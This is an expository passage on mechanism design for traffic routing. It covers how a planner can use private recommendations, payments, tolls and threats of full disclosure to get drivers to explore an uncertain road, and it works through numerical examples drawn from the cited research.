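In the example with forty drivers traveling on Monday and Tuesday, full information discourages a driver from experimenting, while private information keeps the others from using what she learns. A planner who sends private recommendations on Tuesday can direct some drivers to the good road and keep others off it, but has to work out how many can be sent there without discouraging her from experimenting.

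### Three groups who have to agree

On Monday the planner asks one driver, picked at random, to take the risky road. By Tuesday she and the planner know its condition. The other 39 drivers know only the prior p and the rule the planner announced beforehand.

That rule consists of two numbers. The first, g, is how many cars will use the risky road on Tuesday if it proved good. It includes the experimenter, so the planner sends g − 1 of the others to join her. The second, b, is how many of the others the planner sends there if it proved bad. The planner chooses them at random and wants to minimise Tuesday's expected total,

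p × [0.9g² + (40 − g)(50 − g)] + (1 − p) × [150b² + (40 − b)(50 − b)].

A planner who could give orders would choose g = 24 and b = 0. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* shows that a planner who can only recommend must satisfy three groups. For the forty drivers, the groups' constraints are as follows.

- A driver told "safe" must not gain by switching to the risky road:
 p(40 − g)[(50 − g) − 0.9(g + 1)] + (1 − p)(39 − b)[(50 − b) − 150(b + 1)] ≤ 0
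- A driver told "risky" must not gain by switching to the safe road:
 p(g − 1)[0.9g − (51 − g)] + (1 − p)b[150b − (51 − b)] ≤ 0
- The experimenter must expect no more than the 100 minutes that two trips on the safe road would take her:
 (150 − 149.1p) + 0.9pg + (1 − p)(50 − b) ≤ 100

In the first two, each square bracket is the number of minutes a driver loses by obeying, which is negative if obeying saves time. The factors in front weight it by how likely the road is to be in that condition and by how many drivers then get the message.

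### How many cars the experimenter will tolerate

Take p = 0.55, where nobody explores under full information. The experimenter expects to drive for 68 minutes on Monday. If the road is bad, she spends 50 minutes on the safe road on Tuesday, which adds 22.5 minutes to her expected total. If it is good, she needs 0.9 minutes for each car on it, which adds 0.495g. With b = 0, her constraint becomes

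68.0 + 0.495g + 22.5 ≤ 100,

so g can be at most 19.2. She will share the good road with 18 others, but a nineteenth companion would make her refuse on Monday. That is five cars fewer than the social optimum.

The other two constraints hold easily. The planner sends nobody to the risky road when it is bad, so a driver told "risky" knows that it is good. She needs 17.1 minutes there and would need 32 on the safe road. A driver told "safe" puts the chance that the risky road is good at about 40 per cent, because she gets that message for certain if the road is bad and with probability 21/39 if it is good. She expects 42 minutes if she takes the safe road and 98 if she tries the risky one.

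The cap on the good road is very sensitive to p.

| Prior p | Cars on the good road, at most | Total, private information | Total, best recommendations | Total, social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3 | 3,940 | 3,856 | 3,442 |
| 0.53 | 11 | 3,935 | 3,579 | 3,417 |
| 0.55 | 19 | 3,931 | 3,416 | 3,393 |
| 0.56 | 22 | 3,928 | 3,384 | 3,381 |

The totals are expected driver-minutes over both mornings. Under full information, every total would be 4,000. The model and its thresholds come from Meigs and colleagues; the caps and totals come from putting the example's numbers into the three constraints. At p = 0.55, recommendations save 584 of the 607 driver-minutes that a planner with full control could save, while private information saves 69. The planner could save about 2 more driver-minutes by tossing a weighted coin and letting in a 20th car one time in five.

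Once p reaches about 0.563, the experimenter will tolerate all 24 cars, and recommendations achieve the social optimum. When p is just above 0.50, recommendations achieve little, because she will tolerate almost no other cars on the road.

### Sending nobody to a bad road

A planner might consider setting b above zero. If the road is bad, the experimenter spends Tuesday on the safe road with everyone else, and each car the planner moves off the safe road shortens her trip by a minute. At p = 0.55, moving one car saves her 0.45 minutes on average, which is just enough for her to accept a twentieth car on the good road.

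The exchange makes the group worse off on average. Sending a twentieth car down the road saves 15.9 driver-minutes when the road is good, but sending one car loses 61 when it is bad, as on Monday. Weighted by the odds, the group gains 8.7 driver-minutes and loses 27.5.

Sending cars to a bad road also undermines the message, because a driver told "risky" could no longer be sure of a fast trip. The planner doesn't need to send cars there to get the other drivers to follow their recommendations, since drivers told "safe" already have a strong reason to stay on the safe road.

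### Where recommendations run out

Below p = 0.50, no recommendation scheme gets anyone to explore. The planner can offer the experimenter at most the road to herself on Tuesday. She already gets that when information is private, and below 0.50 it isn't enough to make her explore. The planner also can't make refusing any worse for her, because the safe road never takes more than 50 minutes a trip.

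The planner also can't hide the driver who explores among other drivers, as it could in a long line. On the first morning it knows only what the drivers know, so its recommendation gives her no new information, and any gain has to come from her own second trip.

In this example, recommendations help only in a narrow band around p = 0.55. When p is between 0.05 and 0.50, the group would still want the road tested, but getting drivers to test it requires something other than recommendations.

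### What one experiment would cost

The planner can pay the experimenter when a recommendation alone won't persuade her to go first. If the planner puts 24 cars on the good road on Tuesday, as the social optimum requires, her expected loss from going first is 100 − 177.5p minutes, and the planner has to pay her at least the monetary value of that time. The group's expected saving, after accounting for her lost time, is 1,214.7p − 61 driver-minutes.

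| Prior p | Payment to the experimenter, in minutes | Time saved by all forty drivers | Time saved by each other driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82 | 60 | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 182 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 47 | 303 | 9.0 |
| 0.4 | 29 | 425 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 546 | 14.3 |

At p = 0.3, a payment worth 47 minutes saves 303 minutes. The payment comes to about £10 at the roughly £13 an hour that the average London commuter in the strike study took home. If the other 39 drivers split it equally, each would pay the equivalent of 1.2 minutes and save 9 minutes.

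At p = 0.1 the payment is worth making even though it is larger than the group's net saving, because it only moves money between drivers and uses up no time. The other 39 drivers save 143 minutes between them, which covers the payment and leaves 60. Whenever the group as a whole gains from the test, the drivers who benefit can compensate the one who doesn't.

A small payment also helps where recommendations already work. At p = 0.55, paying the experimenter the equivalent of 2.4 minutes would let the planner put 24 cars on the good road instead of 19 and save another 23 driver-minutes.

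### Paying a long line of strangers

Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, asked how much a planner must spend when people arrive one at a time, choose once, and can see every earlier result. The planner cannot keep results secret in this setting, so it has to rely on payment alone. Cohen and Mansour (2018) point out in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* that payment is the simplest way to get people to explore, and that it works even if they know what happened to everyone before them.

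In *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, Bimpikis and Papanastasiou describe two extreme policies. The planner can pay nothing, in which case everybody takes whatever currently looks best. Or it can pay each person the whole difference between the option that looks best and the one the optimal policy would choose. In the earlier example, where the risky road looked 4 minutes slower than the safe one, that payment is worth 4 minutes of travel time. The second policy produces exactly the right amount of exploring, but the total payments can be large.

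Frazier and colleagues studied mixtures of the two, in which the planner lets people choose freely with some fixed probability and otherwise pays them to follow a far-sighted policy. They proved how well any planner can do in the worst case. Let ρ be the share of the best possible discounted reward that the planner wants to guarantee, and β the discounted payments as a share of that same best reward. The planner can guarantee ρ if

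√β + √(1 − ρ) > √δ,

and can't if the left side is smaller. With δ = 0.9, a planner who pays nothing can count on only a tenth of the best reward, which matches the factor of 10 that Li and colleagues found for myopic drivers. Payments worth 6 per cent of the best reward guarantee half of it, 20 per cent guarantee three quarters, and 40 per cent guarantee nine tenths. To guarantee all of it, the planner may have to spend 90 per cent. The first few payments therefore do the most good, and a planner with a limited budget should leave some useful tests undone.

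These figures describe the worst case. In later work on other versions of the problem, total payments grow more slowly than the number of people, so the average payment per person shrinks towards zero. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) proves this for a continuous range of options instead of a short list, and *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) proves a similar result for customers who differ from one another.

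### Combining payments with secrecy and tolls

Papanastasiou, Bimpikis and Savva find in *Crowdsourcing Exploration* that hiding information remains useful even when the planner can also pay customers to explore. Bimpikis and Papanastasiou give a case with a long line of customers that shows how much a planner can achieve by hiding information without paying anyone. A familiar provider has had 18 good experiences and 9 bad ones, and a new provider has had one of each. Showing customers every result captures 6 per cent of the possible benefit of learning, while a simple scheme that hides results captures 84 per cent. Bimpikis and Papanastasiou leave the best combination of messages and payments to future work.

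For the forty drivers, secrecy adds very little to what payment achieves. Each car kept off the good road lowers the payment the experimenter needs by 0.9p minutes, or 0.27 at p = 0.3. Even a planner who minded a minute of payment as much as a minute of driving would cut the good road only from 24 cars to 23.

Payments can also correct how drivers respond to news. *Avoiding Unintended Consequences* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2022) studies a planner who already knows the condition of several parallel roads and makes truthful public announcements about them. As in the accident example, announcements alone can increase total travel time. They never do harm if the planner also sets the optimal toll on each road, recalculated for what drivers have just heard. Those tolls lead drivers to divide among the roads as the planner would want given the shared information, and a planner who uses information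 well can do at least as well with more of it as with less.

Ferguson and colleagues' numerical example has two roads, one with an uncertain fixed delay and the other with an uncertain sensitivity to traffic. Each more detailed announcement increased total travel time without tolls and reduced it with them. However, their analysis did not require anyone to discover the roads' condition, and a toll can hinder that discovery.

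Suppose the planner tells everyone on Tuesday that the risky road is good and charges a toll worth 5 minutes to use it. Exactly 24 cars take it, but the experimenter has to pay too, so her saving falls to 23.4 minutes, and the lowest p at which she will explore rises from 0.57 without the toll to 0.58. If the planner instead pays the same amount to each driver on the safe road, the cars divide in the same way, but she keeps a saving of 28.4 minutes and will explore if p is at least 0.563.

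The subsidy also moves less money, since the planner pays 16 drivers instead of charging 24. Similarly, *Carrots or Sticks?* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2019) shows that subsidies match the performance guarantees of tolls with smaller transfers when drivers are alike. When drivers differ in ways the planner can't see, subsidies do worse than tolls. Several objections to paying for experiments also arise from differences between drivers.

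### Objections to paying

A planner doesn't know how much money would change a particular driver's mind. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) extends the model of Frazier and colleagues to people who value money differently, including some whom no payment would move. The planner bases each person's payment on a hint about them, such as their past purchases. The more informative the hints, the larger the share of the best reward the planner can guarantee. A routing app could get such hints from drivers' past choices, though many drivers would resent a payment based on their personal data.

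Funding the payment is a more basic difficulty. The sums above work because the 39 drivers who benefit could pay the one who doesn't, but a free app has no obvious way to collect 1.2 minutes' worth of money from each of them. They would also have to pay whether or not the road turned out to be good. At p = 0.3 it would be bad 70 per cent of the time, and they would then get only a slightly emptier safe road on Monday. A road authority with toll revenue could fund the payment more easily than an app.

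Fraud depends on what the planner can check. A review site that pays for reviews can't easily tell whether reviewers tried the product carefully. Han and colleagues prove that if the planner sees only the result and not which option a person chose, payment can't get people to choose the right options. For example, if a planner knew only how long each trip took and paid drivers for slow ones, a driver could earn the money by taking the safe road and stopping along the way. GPS traces largely solve this problem because they show which road the driver took, but the planner has to trust the traces.

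Some of the money may go to drivers who would have taken the road anyway. In the forty-driver example, the planner can avoid this by paying nothing when p is above 0.563. Real drivers have different preferences, so somebody who lives at the far end of the risky road may prefer it even at poor odds, and the planner learns from her trip without paying her. *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) shows that when tastes differ enough that every option is somebody's favourite, people explore all the options through their ordinary choices. If tastes also fall into a limited number of types, the total loss from learning need not grow with the number of people.

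*Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* compared its payment scheme with a platform that never explored or paid. The platform without payments did well on real data, and paying had a consistent advantage only in some artificial cases. A planner should therefore check whether anybody already uses a road before paying drivers to try it. A recently reopened road with houses along it probably needs no payment, while a detour through an industrial estate might.

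The model includes only travel time, so it leaves out the danger if "bad" means flooded or icy. A payment of £10 may be fair compensation for an expected delay of 47 minutes, but it would be hard to defend as compensation for driving on a flooded road.

### Who goes first and who stays behind

Meigs and colleagues have the planner choose drivers uniformly at random, so everyone has the same chance of each role. At p = 0.55, a driver who doesn't yet know her role expects to spend 85 minutes over the two mornings under the best scheme, compared with 100 if nobody explores, so everyone would agree to the scheme in advance.

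The planner's choice spreads the benefits very unevenly. The experimenter expects a trip of 99.9 minutes, almost the same as if she had refused, because the planner adds cars to the good road until the experimenter's gain nearly disappears. If the road is bad, she spends 200 minutes travelling and everybody else spends 99. The other drivers expect 85 minutes each, so nearly all of the 584 driver-minutes saved go to people who took no risk. The planner could share the benefit more evenly by letting fewer cars onto the good road, but each car kept out makes somebody else's trip slower. Paying the experimenter would share the benefit without slowing anyone down.

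On Tuesday, if the uncertain road is good, 21 drivers spend 31 minutes on the safe road while 19 others take 17.1 minutes on the other, which the planner knows is better. The scheme works only because those 21 don't know this. If everyone knew, the two roads would take nearly the same time. By paying the experimenter, the planner could put 24 cars on the good road, which would narrow the gap from about 14 minutes to 4.4. Anyone on the safe road who found out could reasonably complain that the app had kept her there for other people's benefit.

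Payment creates a different unfairness. If the planner looks for whoever will test the road for the least money, the drivers who most need the money are the most likely to accept, and they may also be the ones most harmed by arriving two hours late. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) notes that Frazier and colleagues had not considered fairness. Choosing drivers at random, and offering enough that most would accept, avoids putting the risk mainly on poorer drivers. This costs more, and the chosen drivers would still have to be free to refuse.

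## When the road's condition keeps changing

In the two-morning model, a driver who takes the safe road on Tuesday never gets to act on what she sees there. Real commuters drive again on Wednesday, and by then the risky road may have changed. The later part of *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* covers both possibilities. The same drivers travel every morning, indefinitely, and the risky road can switch between good and bad from one trip to the next, with probabilities that everybody knows. The safe road now takes a fixed time, however many cars use it.

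Take forty drivers again and a safe road of 30 minutes. The risky road takes 0.5 minutes per car when it is good and 50.5 when it is bad. A good road turns bad before the next trip one time in a hundred, and a bad road recovers three times in ten. So p is 0.99 on the morning after good news and 0.3 on the morning after bad news, and the average times on the risky road are

- after good news, 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50.5 = 1 minute per car;
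- after bad news, 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 50.5 = 35.5 minutes per car.

These numbers give round averages but are no more realistic than the earlier ones. If fifteen cars were on the road on the morning it failed, each would need more than twelve hours.

### One car after bad news, fifteen after good

After good news, the total travel time with n cars on the risky road is n² + 30(40 − n) driver-minutes on average. It reaches its minimum of 975 at n = 15, compared with 1,200 if everybody takes the safe road. So the planner would like to send fifteen cars on the risky road, saving 225 driver-minutes a trip.

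After bad news about the road, the planner would like to send one driver to test it. She expects to lose 5.5 minutes, but three times in ten she finds that the road has recovered, and the group can then save 225 driver-minutes on every trip until it fails again. A second car would only double both drivers' expected time, to 71 minutes. The planner could also leave the road alone for a morning. By the next trip, the chance that it is good would rise to about one half, and a lone driver's expected time would fall to 25 minutes. But whenever the road had already recovered, the group would lose a day of using it, a much larger loss than the test driver's expected 5.5 minutes.

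Meigs and colleagues limit how bad the bad condition is and how long the conditions last, so that the social optimum always sends one driver onto the risky road after bad news and several after good news. At least one car therefore takes that road every morning, and the planner always knows the road's condition on the last trip. This makes the planner's problem much simpler, because p depends only on that condition and can take only two values.

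### What the other drivers can see

A planner who could only recommend routes would have trouble on the third morning. In the simplest case, which Meigs and colleagues use as an example, the safe road takes 30 minutes, and the risky road, once good, stays good forever and takes 1 minute per car. The optimum is again fifteen cars on the risky road.

Say the experimenter finds on Monday that the uncertain road has turned good. On Tuesday the planner sends fifteen cars there, including hers. The other 25 drivers don't know why they are on the safe road, since they were there on Monday too, when the uncertain road might still have been bad. But they can see that the safe road has only 25 cars, down from 39 on Monday. They know the planner's rule, so they can infer that the uncertain road was good on Monday. They learn this one trip late, but if the road stays good, the information is just as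 useful.

On Wednesday, each of the 25 drivers has a choice. She can keep following the recommendation and take 30 minutes every morning for ever, or she can switch, become the sixteenth car on the good road and take 16 minutes. All 25 can work this out, so drivers switch until about 30 cars are on the good road and it takes 30 minutes as well. The total is then 30 × 30 + 10 × 30 = 1,200 driver-minutes, the same as before anyone discovered that the road was good.

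The two-morning scheme avoided this because Tuesday was its last trip.

Tavafoghi and Teneketzis use their two-day model, in which the planner already knows the risky road's condition, to separate the effects of the different things drivers can learn. If drivers see neither the condition nor the traffic, the planner appears to lose nothing from the second day. When the condition can't change, for example, the planner can tell everyone to repeat the first day's route, and they will still be willing to take it because they have learned nothing since. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis conjecture that the same holds however likely the condition is to persist. Their three simulated examples agree with this, but they prove it only for the two extremes, a condition that never changes and one that is drawn afresh each day.

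The planner is worse off if drivers see the traffic. A driver who counts the cars on her own road can work out how many are on the other, so everyone ends up with the same information. If the planner sends a different number of cars in each condition, drivers can infer the road's condition from the count. If the condition then stays the same, the planner does no better on the second day than by truthfully announcing it.

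One possible remedy is to send the same number of cars in different conditions, so that drivers learn less from the traffic. This wastes some time on the first day but gives the planner more influence on the second. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis find in simulations with three possible conditions that this can be worthwhile when the condition is likely to persist. It would not suit the forty drivers, because they face only two conditions, which call for very different numbers of cars. The planner would have to leave a single car on a good road or send fifteen down a bad one.

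### A scheme with three numbers

Meigs and colleagues take a different approach. Their planner uses the one-trip delay before drivers learn the road's condition, then defers to them once the news has spread. Its recommendations depend on the road's condition on the last two trips.

1. If the road was bad on the last trip, the planner picks one driver at random and sends her there.
2. If it was good on the last trip but bad on the one before, the planner sends the socially optimal number. In the example, the experimenter stays on the road and fourteen others join her.
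3. If it was good on both trips, the planner lets in more cars, enough that those still on the safe road have no reason to switch. The drivers on the good road stay there until it turns bad, and then the planner goes back to the first step.

The second step can use the optimal number because the drivers on the safe road have not yet seen anything unusual. The morning before, only one car was missing from that road, as on every morning after bad news.

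The size of the third number depends on what the drivers on the safe road still hope to gain. If the good road stays good for ever, they have no later gain to wait for. They will accept 30 minutes a day for ever only if switching to the good road would take them at least as long, so the planner has to let 29 cars onto it. The scheme then saves 225 driver-minutes on the first morning and 29 on every morning after that. Fully informed drivers could also settle at 29 cars, since a thirtieth would gain nothing by joining, so the scheme's whole advantage comes from the first morning.

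A road that sometimes fails gives the planner another way to keep drivers following recommendations. After a failure, the drivers on the good road lose their places. When the road recovers, the planner draws a new group of fifteen, and a driver who has been stuck on the safe road has the same chance as anyone else of getting in early. She keeps this chance only if she follows her recommendations, so the planner can hold fewer than 29 cars on the good road and she will still follow them.

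### Why each driver obeys

What a driver knows at the start of a trip depends on which road she took last time and what she saw there, so there are four types of driver. The table applies the scheme to the example's numbers, with 28 cars as the third number. It shows each type's expected time on the coming trip after the message she is most likely to get.

| On the last trip she was | What she knows | Usual message | Minutes if she obeys | Minutes if she switches |
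|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the risky road, which was good | It was good last time | "risky" | 15 or 28 | 30 |
| on the risky road, which was bad | It was bad last time | "safe" | 30 | 71 |
| on the safe road, with one car on the other | It was bad the time before last | "safe" | 30 | 59 |
| on the safe road, with many cars on the other | It was good the time before last | "safe" | 30 | 29.4 |

The first two types of driver have seen the road, and the planner usually recommends what they would have done anyway. A driver who has just found the road bad would need 71 minutes if she went back, because she would share it with another driver the planner has sent there.

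The third type is unsure whether the road has recovered. If she hears "safe", it probably hasn't. If she hears "risky", the planner is either using her as the experimenter or letting her onto a road that has recovered. The second is much more likely, because the planner sends only one driver to test a bad road but lets fourteen new ones onto a recovered one. She can work out that the road had about an 86 per cent chance of being good last time, so she expects the trip to take about 18 minutes. The same method hid the experimenter in a long line of strangers, and it also works on people who travel together every day.

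The hard case is the fourth type. She knows that the road was good a short while ago and has almost certainly stayed good, and she could save about 0.6 minutes this morning by joining it. She stays on the safe road because taking part in the next draw is worth more to her, about 1.2 minutes today with δ = 0.9. With 27 cars on the good road, switching would save her nearly 1.6 minutes, slightly more than the next draw would be worth, so she would switch.

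When the good road turns bad, all the drivers on it know. A driver on the safe road who suddenly hears "risky" can guess this too, because the planner has no other reason to add a car to a group that had settled at 28. Whoever the planner picks therefore knows that she is the experimenter and that she should expect 35.5 minutes instead of 30. She goes because a recovery would guarantee her one of the fifteen places on the next trip, and because refusing would trigger the punishment. At δ = 0.9, these prospects are worth about 17 minutes to her, three times the 5.5 minutes she expects to lose.

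In the example, a less patient driver, with δ below about 0.73, refuses the trip if she knows she is the experimenter. But if a bad road recovered at least 41 per cent of the time, she would expect that first trip to take no more than 30 minutes, and would go even if she ignored future trips.

### The truth as a threat

The punishment is that if anybody ever disobeys, the planner gives everyone full information for ever after.

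This threat consists of telling drivers the truth, which in this model barely helps them when they act on it selfishly. After good news, thirty cars take the risky road, making it as slow as the safe one. After bad news, nobody takes it until it is likely enough to have recovered that a lone driver expects a trip of less than 30 minutes, and only she gains, by a few minutes. Everyone's trip takes about 30 minutes from then on. A driver who switches to the good road therefore gets one faster trip, and afterwards her prospects are no better than if the road did not exist.

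The planner has to punish every driver in order to punish the one who disobeyed. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis consider withholding information from only that driver, but this would do little here. She could still watch the traffic, see fifteen cars using the risky road, and join them for a 16-minute trip. She would be worse off only if the road filled up.

Tavafoghi and Teneketzis leave punishment out of their model. To punish drivers, a planner would have to track where each one went, which may be technically impossible or unacceptable for privacy reasons, and they think punishment may be undesirable in practice. They add that a planner who could punish drivers could get them to follow any division of traffic, provided the drivers are patient enough, the horizon is long enough and the planner always knows something they don't.

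The threat also has to be believable. Once somebody has disobeyed, carrying it out adds as much as 225 driver-minutes of travel time a trip, and all forty drivers would be better off if the planner did not carry it out. A planner who cares only about total travel time would be tempted to back down, and drivers who expected this would not be afraid to switch.

### How close the scheme gets to the optimum

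Meigs and colleagues prove that, when all drivers follow the recommendations, the scheme leads to strictly less travel time than full information. The main reason is the second step, which puts the right number of cars on the road for at least one morning each time it recovers. That would never happen if everyone learned of the recovery at once.

They also prove that the cost comes close to the social optimum as δ approaches 1, if a good road can turn bad. In the example, the third number falls as drivers become more patient.

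| Discount factor δ | Cars the planner must let onto a road that stays good | Driver-minutes saved per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 29 | 29 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 56 |
| 0.93 | 23 | 161 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 225 |

The numbers come from calculating what the next draw is worth to a driver on the safe road at each value of δ. The draw is worth more when the good road is less crowded, so keeping a few cars off that road makes drivers willing to wait longer for a place on it. This is why the third number drops so quickly once δ passes 0.9. At 0.95 the planner no longer needs a third number and can keep fifteen cars on the good road for as long as it stays good.

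A δ of 0.95 asks only modest patience of daily commuters, since it means a trip two months of working days away counts for only about a tenth as much as today's. So if drivers took the punishment seriously, the planner could do nearly as well as one who gave orders. The exception is a road that never failed, which would be harder to manage than an unreliable one. The planner's only reward for waiting is a place on the road after the next recovery, and no amount of patience would make a driver wait for a recovery that will never come.

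Meigs and colleagues also show that when δ is very small, no scheme in the class they consider does better than theirs. Drivers who hardly care about tomorrow can't be made to wait, so the planner sends the optimal number onto the road on the one morning when drivers don't yet know the news, then lets the road fill up. For δ up to one half, the paper narrows the best scheme in the class down to two candidates, so a planner would only have to compare their costs. It gives no exact answer for δ between one half and the limit at 1, where nearly all commuters fall.

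Meigs's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Information and Incentives in Online Platforms*, returns to the problem. For the version without an end date, it claims only that its scheme leads to less travel time than full information does. Another chapter studies selfish drivers who have to learn how travel times depend on traffic. Their traffic eventually divides among the roads as it would have if they had known everything from the start. This makes the punishment more credible in one respect, since uncoordinated drivers tend to end up crowding a good road anyway.

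### Mistakes, noise and schemes outside the class

The scheme's most obvious weakness is that one wrong turn ends it. If each of the forty drivers misses an exit on one trip in a thousand, someone misses one on about 4 per cent of mornings, and the scheme lasts about 25 trips on average, or five working weeks. With one mistake per driver in ten thousand trips, it lasts about a working year. After the first mistake, the planner has to publish everything for ever, even though nobody meant to disobey. A real planner would want to forgive such mistakes, but the theorems assume a planner who never does.

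Shorter punishments can be enough if the planner also shares out the good road differently. When the road stays good for ever, the scheme has to let in 29 cars. The planner could instead draw a new set of fifteen drivers every morning. Each driver's trip would then take 24.4 minutes on average, compared with 30 during the punishment. A driver sent to the safe road could save 14 minutes that morning by switching, but she would lose an average of 5.6 minutes on each trip during the punishment. If the punishment lasts for ever, she obeys whenever δ is above about 0.71. At δ = 0.95, three mornings of crowding are enough to deter her. If one driver in a thousand made a mistake, crowding would then spoil about one morning in ten instead of all of them.

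Drawing new drivers each morning would therefore save 225 driver-minutes a trip, compared with 29 for the scheme with three numbers. This doesn't contradict the theorems of Meigs and colleagues, which compare their scheme only with others in a restricted class. A scheme can be optimal within that class and still save far less than a planner could with patient drivers and a free choice of scheme. Rotation also seems fairer than leaving 25 people on the slow road until the fast one breaks down.

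Zhu and Savla (2022), in *Convergence in a Repeated Non-atomic Routing Game with Partial Signaling*, use no punishment. Only a fixed share of their drivers receive recommendations, and these drivers obey or not depending on how much they regret their past choices as a group. The rest choose whichever road looks faster, given a forecast of what the first group will do. If the recommendations meet the obedience constraints and the roads are parallel, traffic eventually settles at the division the planner intended. A driver who chooses the wrong road does no lasting harm. However, the condition of the roads in this model is drawn independently each time, so yesterday's traffic gives no information about today's conditions, and the planner doesn't have to deal with the late inference or send anyone to find out.

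The scheme also relies on a single car to reveal the road's condition exactly. *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) starts from the more realistic premise that more drivers on a road give a more accurate picture of it, but also slow it down for those who follow. This would matter most after bad news. In the example, sending one car to a road that was bad last time takes the group 5.5 driver-minutes longer than using the safe road, but sending two takes 82 longer and sending three about 230. So a second report adds a lot of delay just when the planner has only one to go on. A lucky trip that makes a bad road look good also does much more harm than an unlucky one that makes a good road look bad. In the first case the planner sends fifteen cars down the bad road, while in the second the group mostly loses one morning's saving.

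Li and Duan also treat drivers as myopic, in which case the threat of slower trips later doesn't influence them. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* extends the setting from one uncertain road to several, with drivers who arrive at random. Instead of using the threat, the planner shows drivers the latest reports at some times and hides them at others.

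## When crowding makes drivers explore too much

A planner has a reason to show drivers the latest reports at some times and hide them at others only if drivers sometimes overuse the uncertain road. This can happen when each car leaves some delay for the next. Hongbo Li and Lingjie Duan, of Singapore University of Technology and Design, have studied several versions of this problem, and the schemes, bounds and traffic experiments below are all theirs. Duan also co-wrote the earlier two-path study in which hiding past reports was enough.

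### A jam that the next driver inherits

In the model of *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, at most one driver sets out in each short period. She chooses between a safe road and one or more risky ones. Delay carries over on every road from one period to the next:

next delay = a × present delay + d

Here a is the share of the current delay that remains a period later, and d is the delay that a car adds by using the road, or zero if no car uses it. On the safe road, a is a fixed number below 1 that everybody knows. On a risky road in good condition, a is below 1, so a jam clears. In bad condition, a is 1 or more, so a jam lasts or grows even if nobody joins it.

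As in the earlier two-path study, a risky road switches between good and bad by chance, regardless of traffic. The app uses drivers' hazard reports to update p and estimate the delay on each road. The road's current condition affects only the next driver's trip, because the current driver faces the delay that is already there. A myopic driver therefore takes the risky road whenever its estimated delay is shorter, ignoring her effect on later drivers.

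Drivers can explore the risky road too much. Suppose everyone is sure that the risky road is good, that half of any delay on it clears before the next driver arrives, and that each car adds 10 minutes. With a car in every period, the delay settles at 20 minutes. The safe road's delay is 21 minutes and hardly fades, so every driver takes the risky road to save a minute. If one driver took the safe road instead, the next three would find delays of 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes on the risky road. The driver who switched would lose a minute, and later drivers would save 20 minutes in total.

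Drivers can also explore too little. Suppose a jam on the risky road clears completely between cars if the road is good, which has probability 0.9, and grows tenfold each period if it is bad. The jam's expected size stays constant, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the app's estimate for the risky road stays at 21 minutes until someone tries it. The safe road has settled at 20 minutes, and each car adds 1 minute to either road. Myopic drivers therefore stay on the safe road forever. With a driver in every period and δ = 0.9, their discounted total is 200 minutes. If the first driver tried the risky road and later drivers used it only if it was good, the expected total would be about 47 minutes.

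Li and Duan prove that each risky road has a threshold value of p. When p is above it, selfish drivers never under-explore the road, and when p is below it, they never over-explore it. The threshold lies between the long-run share of time that the road is good and the value of p at which the risky road's delay fades as fast, on average, as the safe road's. These two values are 0.5 and 0.6 in their numerical example, and the threshold is 0.55. When p is high, a jam will probably clear on its own, so the planner gains by keeping cars off the road for a while. When p is low, the planner gains more from finding out whether the road has recovered.

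### Why the loss from sharing has no limit

When the app shares everything and drivers choose selfishly, the price of anarchy is at least

1 / (1 − δ^(1/λ)),

where λ is the chance that a driver sets out in any given period. The average gap between drivers is 1/λ periods, so δ^(1/λ) is the weight on the next driver's trip relative to this one's. With δ = 0.9 the bound is 10 if a driver sets out in every period, 5.3 if one sets out in every second period and 2.4 if one sets out in every fifth.

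The proof uses an extreme version of the under-exploration example, in which the bad condition is very rare and each car adds almost no delay. Selfish drivers face the safe road's delay on every trip. Under the optimal policy, one driver faces a similar delay once, and later drivers face almost none. The ratio of selfish to optimal total delay is therefore the discounted number of trips. As δ approaches 1, future trips count almost in full and the ratio grows without limit. The proof spaces drivers evenly, but random gaps would raise the ratio, from 5.3 to 5.5 in the middle case.

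With a driver in every period, the bound is 1/(1 − δ), the same as for myopic drivers on roads without crowding, so crowding does not explain why the loss is so large. Crowding adds the opposite mistake, exploring too much, which makes the loss harder to fix.

### Why hiding every report fails

Without crowding, a planner who hides past reports and sends only recommendations can get drivers to follow the optimal policy. When drivers inherit jams, a driver who sees no reports doesn't know how long the current jam is. She assumes the roads have settled into their long-run pattern, compares only how quickly they clear on average, and takes the risky road if it clears faster.

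Suppose the safe road is clear today, while the risky road has a 60-minute jam that will vanish before the next driver arrives. Each car adds 1 minute. The uninformed driver takes the risky road and loses an hour, and each driver after her needs a minute. With δ = 0.9, the discounted total is 69 minutes. If she had taken the safe road, it would have been 8.1. With a ten-hour jam, the first total would be about 75 times the second. Because the jam can be arbitrarily long, the price of anarchy is infinite.

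Li and Duan add that recommending the safe road wouldn't help, because the driver is almost certain that the risky road is faster. This argument depends on her believing that such a jam is practically impossible. A driver who knew that long jams sometimes happen would take an unexpected recommendation as a sign of one. Also, only one driver in the example bears the loss, and only once. The theorem shows that hiding gives no guarantee, but not that it usually does badly.

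### Selective disclosure

Their remedy is a scheme called selective information disclosure. The planner always recommends the road the optimal policy would choose, and never shows p, past routes or past reports. It shows the current estimated delays only when the optimal policy chooses the safe road but a driver without information would take a risky one.

If the risky roads clear more slowly than the safe road on average, an uninformed driver would take the safe road, so the planner never shows the delays. Drivers then follow the recommendations because, as without crowding, the recommended risky trips are no slower on average than safe ones. The scheme reaches the social optimum in this case. The proof again assumes that the system has run for a long time, and it treats the safe road's travel time as constant, although the model lets traffic change it.

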